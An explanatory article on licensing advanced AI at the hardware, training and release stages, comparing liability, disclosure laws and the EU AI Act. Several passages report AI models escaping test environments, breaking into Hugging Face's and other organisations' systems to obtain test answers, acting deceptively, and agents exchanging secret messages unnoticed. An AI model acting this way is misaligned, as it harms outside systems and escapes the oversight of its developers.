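# Licensing advanced AI at every stage, from buying chips to releasing models

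## What a licence is and the three stages it can cover

A full-lifecycle licensing regime for artificial intelligence is a set of laws that require a company to get government permission at each major step in making an advanced AI system. US senators, AI researchers and some heads of AI companies have argued for versions of it since 2023.

Under the fullest version, a company would need three licences from the regulator to build and release a new model. It would first apply for a hardware licence, which would allow it to buy or rent the thousands of specialised chips required. The regulator might ask who owns the company and how well it guards the building and the network. Once it had the chips, the company would apply for a development licence, stating how large a model it meant to train and what tests it would run during training. After training, it would submit the test results and apply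 for a deployment licence, which it would need before customers could use the model. Each licence would carry conditions, and the regulator could withdraw it from a company that broke them.

### From chips to release

A computing cluster is a large group of AI chips, wired together closely enough to work on a single calculation. Some AI companies own their clusters, but many rent time on clusters owned by Microsoft, Google or Amazon, so the owner of the hardware and the developer of the model are often different firms. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) gives an example in which Microsoft would hold the licence for the data centre and OpenAI would hold the licences for training and release.

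The computing power, or compute, used in a training run is measured by counting arithmetic operations, or FLOP. American proposals repeatedly use the figure of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A run of that size requires a cluster of chips. An AI chip widely used in 2023 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 per cent of that over a long run. At that rate, one chip would need roughly 8,000 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, while 30,000 chips would need a little over three months. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimated that only a few companies could manage runs this large, and only once or twice a year. A regulator who starts with the hardware therefore has few applicants.

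A model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. Before training, they are random and the model can do nothing useful. During training, the cluster passes enormous quantities of text and other data through the model, compares the model's output with the data, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to improve the match. The trained weights encode the model's abilities, such as writing software or solving mathematical problems, and fit on a few disk drives. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying for the training, and can train it further, for instance to remove its safeguards.

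Licensing proposals mostly concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models about as capable as the best that exist at the time. Under this definition, a model drops out of the class as better ones appear. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager instead define a frontier model as a highly capable general model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. Under their definition, an ageing model might stay in the class for as long as it could help someone design a chemical weapon. A legislature would have to choose between the two definitions, because only the first lets obligations lapse with time.

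A company can release a model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a website or a programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send requests and receive answers. The company can then see the traffic, refuse requests, close accounts or switch the model off. Or it can publish the weights, as Meta did with its Llama models. Anyone can then download and alter the open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, treats publishing weights as irreversible and calls for stronger safeguards around it. Some analysts therefore divide the deployment stage in two. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), for example, examines three gates, on training, publishing weights and API access, and leaves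 out hardware.

Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, comes between training and release. Staff may have a new model write the company's code well before any customer sees it. A licence that applied only to public release would not cover this use. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak controls on training and internal use among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

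### Permission and other kinds of rule

*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) defines licensing as a requirement to apply for and receive government approval before engaging in a specified activity. Several other instruments resemble licensing, and the differences are easiest to see in everyday examples. Those in the first, second and fourth rows below come from the National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), a guide to how American states regulate trades.

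| Instrument | What it involves | Everyday example | Can the activity begin without an official's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Applying, meeting set conditions and waiting for approval | A doctor's licence to practise | No |
| Registration | Putting a name and details on an official list | A building contractor who registers with the state | Yes, once the name is on the list |
| Notification | Telling an authority about a particular plan or event | A homeowner who phones the utility companies before digging | Yes |
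| Voluntary certification | Earning a title that others may do without | A certified medical assistant | Yes |
| Audit | Letting an independent checker compare conduct with a standard | An accountant's check of a company's books | Yes |
| Liability | Paying for harm after it happens | A customer who sues the maker of a faulty ladder | Yes |

A rule's label is a poor guide to whether it is licensing, certification or registration. The National Governors Association gives the example of the "certified nurse aide", who cannot do the job in a federally regulated nursing home without the certificate and so in effect holds a licence. AI proposals have the same problem. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a "model certification process", but it is a licensing scheme because no firm could start training a large model without the regulator's authorisation. Registration can also come close to licensing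 when the law bans unregistered models, but a registrar only records the details, while a licensing authority judges the application and can refuse it.

Licensing can be combined with other instruments. A licence may require regular audits, for example, and a licensed doctor can still be sued. Approval regulation, the system for medicines and aircraft, is closely related to licensing, but the permission applies to a product. A firm may not sell the product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator has accepted experimental evidence that it is safe. A deployment licence for an AI model would be much like this kind of approval, while a hardware licence would be more like a permit to run a hazardous plant.

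Nebraska considers licensing appropriate for an occupation that meets four conditions, which the National Governors Association reproduces. The potential harm to the public must be serious, practitioners must work without close supervision, the activity must be easy to distinguish from others, and it must not consist mainly of things that anyone may freely do. Training a frontier model plausibly meets the first two conditions and, given its cost, the fourth. The third is harder to meet because large training runs use the same chips and much the same methods as a lot of harmless computing. The law therefore needs a dividing line, such as a compute threshold, but Guha and colleagues warn that a developer could stay below one by building several smaller models and combining their outputs.

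### What the licences are meant to prevent

Licensing is preventive regulation because officials decide whether to allow an activity before it begins, and so before it can cause harm. In a liability case, a court can award money to someone injured by a product, but it can do little about a stolen model or a released pathogen. The case for requiring permission in advance rests on severe harms like these that are hard to undo, and its advocates focus mainly on three.

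Misuse is the most familiar risk. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager list designing chemical weapons and attacking safety-critical software among the abilities that would make a model dangerous. Developers cannot reliably predict such abilities, which is the main reason to require tests before release. Researchers have repeatedly found new abilities in finished models, sometimes by giving a model extra tools or a little more training, so one round of tests may not be enough. Anderljung and colleagues want the assessments repeated when new information emerges.

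Theft of weights matters because a frontier model costs far more to train than to run, so a group that could never afford the training could afford to use a stolen copy. The risk begins before release, as soon as the weights are worth stealing. Smith points out that a rival state could take a model trained on a poorly secured cluster. By the time a regulator considered a deployment licence for that model, the theft would already have happened. This is the strongest practical argument for extending licences back to hardware and training.

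Loss of control means that a model acts in ways its developers did not intend and cannot readily stop. Developers have tested, for example, whether a model can copy itself out of the computers that hold it. In 2023 loss of control was largely a worry about future systems. By November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was citing recent incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of test environments and got into government systems. Such an escape can happen before a model leaves the company, when a licence covering only public release would not apply.

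This does not settle whether licensing is the right remedy. Anderljung and colleagues, including co-authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, said it was unclear how likely the next generation of models was to have dangerous capabilities, but that the probability was high enough to justify targeted regulation. They left open whether a licensing regime was yet warranted or feasible.

### The idea since 2023

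Licensing drew wide political attention in the United States at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, officially recorded in the Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Senator Lindsey Graham noted that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from a commission, and asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whether AI tools should need licences too. Altman agreed. When later asked for specific reforms, Altman first proposed an agency that would license every AI project above a set level of capability and could revoke those licences. Altman told another senator that the scheme was meant for much more powerful future systems and that the models of the day did not need it. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration conducts for medicines. Christina Montgomery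 of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI, under existing regulators, and on licences would say only "some of them, potentially, yes".

The two senators who led that subcommittee, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework for legislation in September 2023. According to the text from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, govern their data and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules. The framework covered chips only through export controls, so it did not license domestic clusters. It never became law; AGORA's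 *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI legislation, records it only as a proposal. In 2024, four other senators proposed federal oversight covering hardware, development and deployment, according to the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a narrower bill in 2025. It would require developers to submit models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for federal evaluation and fine them $1 million for each day a model operated without clearance, as Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further, proposing to halt advanced AI development until a new regulator had rules and review processes in place. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats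 Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, described the result as in effect a federal permit to work on advanced AI.

As of December 2026, no country operates all three licences. The Sanders–Casar bill is not law. A separate Senate draft, described in September by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would give the government power to stop a dangerous model. Under the executive order of June 2026, American developers share models with federal evaluators. This arrangement is formally voluntary, and the Hoover Institution notes that the order expressly forbids reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. By July it was already in doubt how voluntary the arrangement was in practice, as Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, and the government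 began to control some releases that year. The United States requires export licences for advanced chips bound for certain countries, but an American company needs no licence to install the same chips at home.

Other governments have at most parts of the scheme. Britain has no legislation on frontier AI, and its AI Security Institute needs developers' cooperation to see a model before release. The European Union's AI Act, which *Beyond Training* (2026) calls the most concrete threshold regime now in force, places duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount of training compute, but they do not need a permit to start training. China comes closest to licensing at the release stage. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of many public chatbots to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities, but exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering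 them to the public.

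## Permission in advance compared with liability and disclosure

A government can set conditions on a dangerous activity before anyone gets hurt, or make those responsible pay afterwards. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) identified four considerations that determine which approach works better: how much officials know about the risk compared with the firms that create it, whether a firm could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident between private parties, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraints. The paper long predates frontier models, but all four considerations apply to them.

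### Four tests applied to frontier AI

Liability can give a developer too little reason to take precautions when the potential harm exceeds what it can pay. In an invented example, a developer worth $100 billion is about to run a model that has a 2 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A precaution costing $5 billion would cut the chance to 1 per cent. Expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) would fall from $20 billion to $10 billion, so society would gain $10 billion for $5 billion. But a court cannot take more than the developer has, so the developer's expected liability would fall only from $2 billion to $1 billion. The developer would skip the precaution because it would be spending $5 billion to save $1 billion.

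A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), gives the general form. The socially optimal spending on care, *x*, minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*, where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident given that spending and *h* is the harm. A firm that faces only liability minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance that someone sues and min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets, *y*. If *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*, the firm takes too little care. In the invented example, *q* is 1, and the developer would have to be worth $500 billion for the precaution to pay for itself. If victims sued only half the time, it would have to be worth the full $1 trillion.

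The argument is therefore weaker for Google, whose parent company is worth trillions of dollars, than for a start-up. A legislature could also address the shortfall directly by requiring firms to hold minimum assets or buy insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such requirements can lead firms to take more care but may shut out some firms with few assets. Compulsory insurance works well when the insurer can observe how careful the firm is. An insurer of a frontier developer would have to inspect the developer's security and test results, which is much of what a licensing authority would do.

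The chance of a lawsuit also matters. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source, or the harm may be spread thinly over many people. Someone attacked with the help of an open-weight model may never learn which model the attacker used. Even a direct intrusion can go unnoticed. In July 2026, Anthropic found that its models had got into the computer systems of three organisations during tests. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had detected the activity, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

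Differences in knowledge usually favour liability, because a firm knows its own operations better than an official does. The regulator in Shavell's model cannot tell firms apart, so it has to set a single standard, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the riskier ones. AI developers do understand their models better than officials do, and Smith notes that the US government lacks expertise in machine learning. But a regulator with only a few developers to oversee could examine each one separately. Developers also lack much of the knowledge that officials lack, because they often discover what a model can do only after training it. And governments know some things that developers do not, for example about nuclear weapons. In an extended version of Shavell's model, a firm that underestimates a danger known to the regulator takes even less care than it would if the limits on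 its liability were the only problem.

The last test is the cost of running the system. Courts examine a firm's conduct only when harm occurs, whereas a regulator must also check firms that never hurt anyone. Shavell (2012) shows that this makes negligence law, under which careless parties pay for the harm they cause, inherently cheaper to enforce than regulation. The saving would be small with so few frontier developers, but regulatory reviews also delay users' access to useful models.

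Firms' limited ability to pay and their chance of escaping a lawsuit favour rules in advance, running costs slightly favour liability, and knowledge could favour either. In Shavell's model, it is usually best to use both. The regulator sets a lower standard than it would alone, and the threat of lawsuits pushes the riskier firms to exceed it. Liability adds nothing only when a firm's assets, or the chance of a lawsuit, are so low that the threat doesn't change its behaviour. This is probably the case for many developers when the harm is a trillion-dollar disaster, but it is not the case for everyday harms such as faulty code or bad financial advice.

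This argument supports safety rules but does not yet justify licences, because a government could enforce Shavell's standard through inspections and fines without making anyone wait for a permit. Requiring permission first helps when a single breach would cause irreversible harm, or when officials cannot write an adequate standard in advance because nobody knows what the next model will be able to do.

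### A model of approval, withdrawal and liability

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, study what happens when the firm and the regulator both have to learn whether a product is safe. In their model, a new product is either good or bad for society. The firm pays for tests, and everyone sees the results. Each result, and later experience with the product on the market, raises or lowers the estimated probability that the product is good. Someone has to decide how low the probability must fall before the firm gives up testing, how high it must rise before the product goes on sale, and how low it must fall after launch before the product is withdrawn. An unregulated firm in this model would skip the tests, sell at once and never withdraw the product, because it earns as much from a bad product as from a good one.

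The law can change how a firm tests, launches and withdraws a product in three ways. Under liability, the firm makes all the decisions but pays a charge for as long as a bad product stays on sale. Under withdrawal regulation, the firm decides when to launch, and a regulator can later order the product off the market. Under approval, which Henry and colleagues call authorisation, the regulator controls both launch and withdrawal, and the firm decides only how long to keep testing.

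Approval works less well than liability when the firm captures most of the benefit of a good product. If the firm captures all the benefit, making it pay for the full harm of a bad product gives it the same incentives as society, and no regulator is needed. Under approval, the same firm would collect the profits if the product turned out well but pay nothing if it turned out badly, so it would keep testing unpromising products for too long. The regulator could discourage this by setting a stricter standard for approval, but good products would then reach the market later than they should.

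The ranking reverses when much of the benefit goes to other people, as with a vaccine that also protects those who do not take it. Under full liability, the firm would then bear all the harm of a bad product but receive only part of the benefit of a good one, so it would abandon promising products too early. Henry and colleagues find that approval works better in this case. The regulator should drop liability and set a lower bar for approval than it would if it controlled the testing itself. Between the two extremes, a combination of approval, withdrawal and some liability works best.

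Frontier AI is probably closer to the vaccine end, since users and scientists can gain far more from a model than they pay for it. The result would then favour approval, though a more lenient kind than most advocates of licensing want. The reason would also differ from theirs, because approval would serve to keep developers willing to experiment.

Several of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. It assumes that harm arises only after launch, and that testing costs money but hurts no one. It also assumes that withdrawing a product ends the harm, which is true of an AI model on the developer's own servers but not of published weights. The firm can always pay what it owes, contrary to Shavell's second test. Harm builds up gradually, so a firm facing liability has a reason to stop when evidence of harm appears. Henry and colleagues also consider a version in which the harm comes as a single adverse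 event. Because the damage is then already done, liability no longer gives the firm a reason to withdraw, and the regulator has to force it to. Correcting any of these assumptions would strengthen the case for acting early. But the model also assumes that the regulator always pursues the public interest, and correcting that would weaken the case. The paper leaves aside regulatory capture and the difficulty of building expertise in a fast-moving industry.

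*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) examines a related problem, in which important information emerges only once an activity is under way and undoing it is costly. A regulator of AI would face both difficulties with open-weight models, because wide use might reveal a danger that no test had found, after it was too late to recall the copies.

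### Harm before release

An incident in July 2026 showed that testing AI models can itself cause harm. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of the usual safeguards turned off, when the models escaped an isolated test environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release.

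Prompted by OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found the three intrusions, the earliest from April. It had told its models that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left a connection open. The company therefore regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. However, one model carried on after recognising that it had probably reached a real system, while a newer one stopped.

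The British government's AI Security Institute also reported deceptive behaviour and harmful activity by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during its tests (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*). By late September, the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*), though some may prove to be minor.

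These cases support controls before release, but they also complicate the argument for licensing, because the models did the damage during safety tests and a release licence would require more such tests. A development licence could require secure test environments, and an inspector might have found the open connection that Anthropic and its contractor had overlooked, but might also have missed it. OpenAI's disclosure brought Anthropic's incidents to light. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI published its account, and had found all three intrusions by the following day.

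### Disclosure laws and the European alternative

California, New York and Illinois have all chosen disclosure over permission. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes their three laws, which are built around transparency, written safety frameworks and incident reports. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the policy organisation Center Forward (2026), it requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and report incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* explains that the law is aimed at catastrophic risk, defined in the law as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks, which includes bills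 in Michigan and Massachusetts.

Disclosure costs less than licensing and does not delay a release. It also works well alongside liability, because incident reports and protected whistleblowers make victims more likely to learn whom to sue, which raises *q* in Shavell's formula. They do not change *y*, the developer's assets. The company in the invented example could publish a full account of its risks, skip the $5 billion precaution and release the model. Disclosure also depends on a competent reader. According to a paper from Georgetown University, regulation could stop at transparency unless recipients can check the information.

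The usefulness of a disclosure law depends on which incidents companies must report. Two members of Congress cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger when they introduced a federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July 2026. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill's reporting duty covers only events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in happened during a structured test, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report it under the bill.

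The European Union's AI Act imposes heavier duties but still doesn't require prior approval. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the usual American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, order a developer to restrict or recall one, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In Henry and colleagues' terms, this is withdrawal regulation with a safety standard. Like any recall, it works poorly once the weights are public. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for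 tests in real-world conditions, so it is debatable whether it covers an agent that escapes from a laboratory test into real systems.

The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale think the Act should go further. In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they argue that rules applied after the fact have repeatedly failed vulnerable people, who often have no practical way to obtain redress. They would make developers of high-risk systems prove before deployment that their products are secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate to the task and open to correction. The Act does require an assessment before a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, goes on sale, but providers usually carry it out themselves. Malgieri and Pasquale are concerned mainly with how people use AI, so their licence could cover a small model that unfairly rejects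 job applicants, which a licence for frontier models would not cover.

### What each approach would catch

The table compares how the approaches would deal with four situations. The entries are inferences from how the rules work, not from decided cases.

| Situation | Liability | State disclosure laws | EU AI Act | Release licence for frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer skips a precaution against a disaster it could never pay for | Weak deterrent | May reveal the risk, but the release goes ahead | Breach of duty; the Commission can act once it knows | Regulator can refuse permission until the developer takes the precaution |
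| An agent escapes during an internal test | Victims can sue if they find out | Depends on which incidents the law makes reportable | Uncertain, because of the exclusion for testing | Outside its scope; would need a development licence |
| A danger that no test detected appears after release | Compensation, and a reason to fix the fault | Reports can warn other developers | Commission can restrict or recall the model | Missed at approval; regulator can withdraw the licence |
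| A small hiring model discriminates | Rejected applicants can sue | Outside their scope | High-risk duties, not yet in force in December 2026 | Outside its scope |

Only licensing makes a developer wait when the evidence is incomplete. Under liability or disclosure rules, a company can release a model while officials are still trying to understand it. But licensing also delays safe models, and the approval of medicines offers the longest record of the harm such delays cause.

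A legislature that chose licensing would still have to decide whether people could sue a licensed developer. The US Supreme Court has ruled both ways on similar questions. Henry and colleagues cite *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which federal approval protected the maker of a medical device from lawsuits, and *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), in which approval of a drug and its label did not. Schwartzstein and Shleifer, who assume that courts and regulators both make mistakes, find that such protection can be efficient when an activity's benefits to society exceed the harm that too little precaution might cause. For AI, protection from lawsuits would encourage companies to build useful models they might otherwise abandon for fear of being sued. But it would also weaken their incentive to look for dangers the regulator's tests had missed, and to withdraw a faulty model before the regulator ordered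 them to.

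## The main designs for licensing every stage

A legislature that decides to require permission must also choose when and how often developers have to ask for it. In January 2024 Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at the American research organisation RAND, described three possible structures.

### One licence or several

In the simplest structure Smith describes, a developer gets a single licence before work begins and keeps it by meeting conditions throughout training and release. Alternatively, each stage could have its own licence, and the hardware's owner could hold a different one from the developer. Or the law could require a licence only for release, but let the regulator review how the developer trained the model, including how secure the training was.

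If OpenAI trained a model in Microsoft's data centre under separate licences, each company would answer to the regulator for its own part. With a single licence, OpenAI would presumably hold it, and the regulator could influence Microsoft only through the conditions it set for OpenAI. With a backward-looking release licence, OpenAI would train the model first and then have to show that Microsoft's data centre had been secure. A company that spends a billion dollars on training has a strong reason to avoid a refusal, so it would probably take care from the start. But the threat of refusal works only on a company that wants to release the model, and a refusal cannot recover stolen weights.

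Smith argues that requirements must apply at every stage in some form, but does not choose among the three structures. The requirements would include limits on who can access the model weights, protection against disloyal staff, and tests at regular intervals during training, before release and afterwards. Any of the three structures could include these requirements. The other designs differ mainly in which requirements they turn into a separate permission.

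### Designs that license the data centre

Microsoft had already proposed separate licences for models and data centres in May 2023, a week after Sam Altman's Senate testimony. Its paper *Governing AI* endorsed his call for licences to develop and deploy highly capable models, and argued that enforcing them would also require licensing data centres. Data centre hardware is large and hard to hide, whereas model weights cross borders easily. For example, the supercomputer in Iowa that OpenAI used to develop GPT-4 had more than 10,000 advanced chips.

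To get a licence, a data-centre operator would have to meet standards for network security, physical security and safety controls. The developer of a powerful model would have to use a licensed data centre or build one and get it licensed. The operator would carry out know-your-customer checks, a practice borrowed from banking, and might report any computing use that looked like a large training run. The regulator could then check whether the customer had a licence to develop the model. For the developer's licence, Microsoft suggested advance notice of large runs, a risk assessment, and testing by experts inside and outside the company. It proposed starting with a compute threshold and soon replacing it with one based on capabilities.

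Microsoft had an interest in the rules because it would have been among the few companies holding a data-centre licence. It continued to support licensing that autumn, when its *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) supported much of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework and called for developers to know "their customer, their cloud, and their content".

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, proposes a similar design with specific thresholds in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Any model that takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train would need a training licence, and any cloud provider or data centre that runs at more than 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s would need a compute licence. The compute threshold is low, equal to about 100 of the AI chips widely used in 2023. A cluster of that size would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10<sup>25</sup>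 FLOP, so the compute licence would cover many operators that could not realistically train a model large enough to need a training licence. This would make it harder to split a large training run among small sites, but many more operators would have to apply.

The group's third licence covers applications, which are products that other companies build on a licensed model. It is meant to address the fact that a developer can make an approved model more capable by modifying it. ControlAI's paper of the same title, a version for the United States, would also have applicants declare the purposes and sectors the model would serve. An application would be approved automatically if it closely resembled an approved one and added no significant capability. So many firms build products on a few leading models that the scheme would depend on most applications being approved this way.

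Neither version includes a separate licence for a model's first release. In the American one, the developer's deployment plans are part of the application to train, so the regulator would have to judge much of the release before the model existed. ControlAI would partly make up for this with prohibitions that apply to models of any size. They cover systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their test environments or improve other AI systems, and any system without a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe enough). A regulator could withdraw the licences of a developer that broke these rules, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges.

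### Designs that only monitor the hardware

In a letter of April 2024 (Office of Sen. Reed, 2024), Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a framework that would oversee all three stages but require a licence only to release a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing hardware would report the transactions and vet their customers. Developers would notify the government before training a model above the threshold, and protect it from theft.

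The licence would come in tiers. A low-risk model could get permission for open-weight release, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers. The regulator would be allowed to consider only whether the developer had guarded sufficiently against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the control of advanced AI, welcomed the framework in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) but thought this list too narrow, arguing that autonomous systems could cause a catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning users.

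In December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan introduced a bill based on the framework, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It replaced the framework's licence with a weaker power to veto releases. A developer would run a test designed by a new office in the Commerce Department, send in the results and give written notice that it intended to release the model. The office could then start a review, to be finished within 90 days, and could prohibit the release if the developer had not dealt with the risks. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. This is closer to notification than to licensing, because the office did not have to approve a model or even review it. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and other breaches could bring penalties of up to $1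 million a day.

The bill left two large gaps. The veto did not cover internal use, because the bill defined deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody. The reporting rule covered only data centres with a capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. A cluster just below that limit, running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, could complete a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in about a month without its owner having to report it. The Senate never voted on the bill, and AGORA now lists it as defunct.

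The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a broader model bill in the same month as the senators' framework. Its *Model Legislation* (2024) combined permits with hardware monitoring, a dedicated government office, emergency powers and changes to civil liability. Combining permits with liability fits Shavell's finding that using both usually works better than using either alone. After the emergency powers drew criticism, Green-Lowe replied for the group in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. The draft had no sponsor in Congress, according to the news service Politico Pro, as quoted in the post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). A year later the group published a successor centred on testing requirements, according to its *Model Legislation* page.

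*Certified Safe* offers the most detailed procedure. Its two points of approval are adapted from how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. Before training, the developer describes the model, gives a timetable and estimates how the model's capabilities will progress. The regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures, then authorises the run. While training proceeds under monitoring, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document stating how the developer may deploy it and what safety measures must continue.

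Writing the requirements during training has an advantage over ControlAI's approach because the regulator can respond to the capabilities the model is developing. It also tells the developer, before the model is finished, what the release decision will depend on.

The same report identifies five difficulties with its own design:

- A company might deploy a model without permission, for instance by using it internally.
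- The regulator would need a complete list of requirements that a developer could actually demonstrate.
- Each requirement would need a reliable experiment.
- A compute threshold might bring in models that are safe.
- The process might slow American innovation.

The second and third are the most serious for the design as a whole, because a certificate means little if the list omits a danger or the experiment fails to detect it. The report treats better evaluations, a first attempt at release requirements, and methods of tracking and detecting compute use as equally urgent. Without those methods, a regulator might never learn that a developer had started an unauthorised run.

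### A ban alongside approval

The Sanders–Casar bill of September 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, combines licensing with a permanent ban. It would pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence writes rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), developers would then submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout.

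Under the bill, no one could get approval for superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

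The prohibition would also cover systems with certain "precursor" traits. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the bill as defining these as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, beginning with the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call reports that the others include deceiving humans and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and the ban on deployment would apply inside a company too.

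Reason points out that the sponsors themselves said in September that existing models could automate research and hack into computers, both of which are on the bill's list of banned traits. If so, the ban would already cover the leading models, and the department would have few frontier models left to license. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might be able to make a model lawful by removing the banned trait. Removing research ability could be difficult, because it depends on the same programming and reasoning skills that customers pay for.

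The sponsors argue that companies have already shown they cannot control their systems. According to their announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors also note that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to halt or delay work if their safeguards fell behind. A law would make such promises enforceable, though it could do so without a permanent ban.

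Some people in the industry endorsed the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes supporters who work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, one of whom considered an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Gary Marcus, who had asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, still wanted one and was open to a temporary pause. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed a permanent ban by one country alone. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but preferred a more measured approach.

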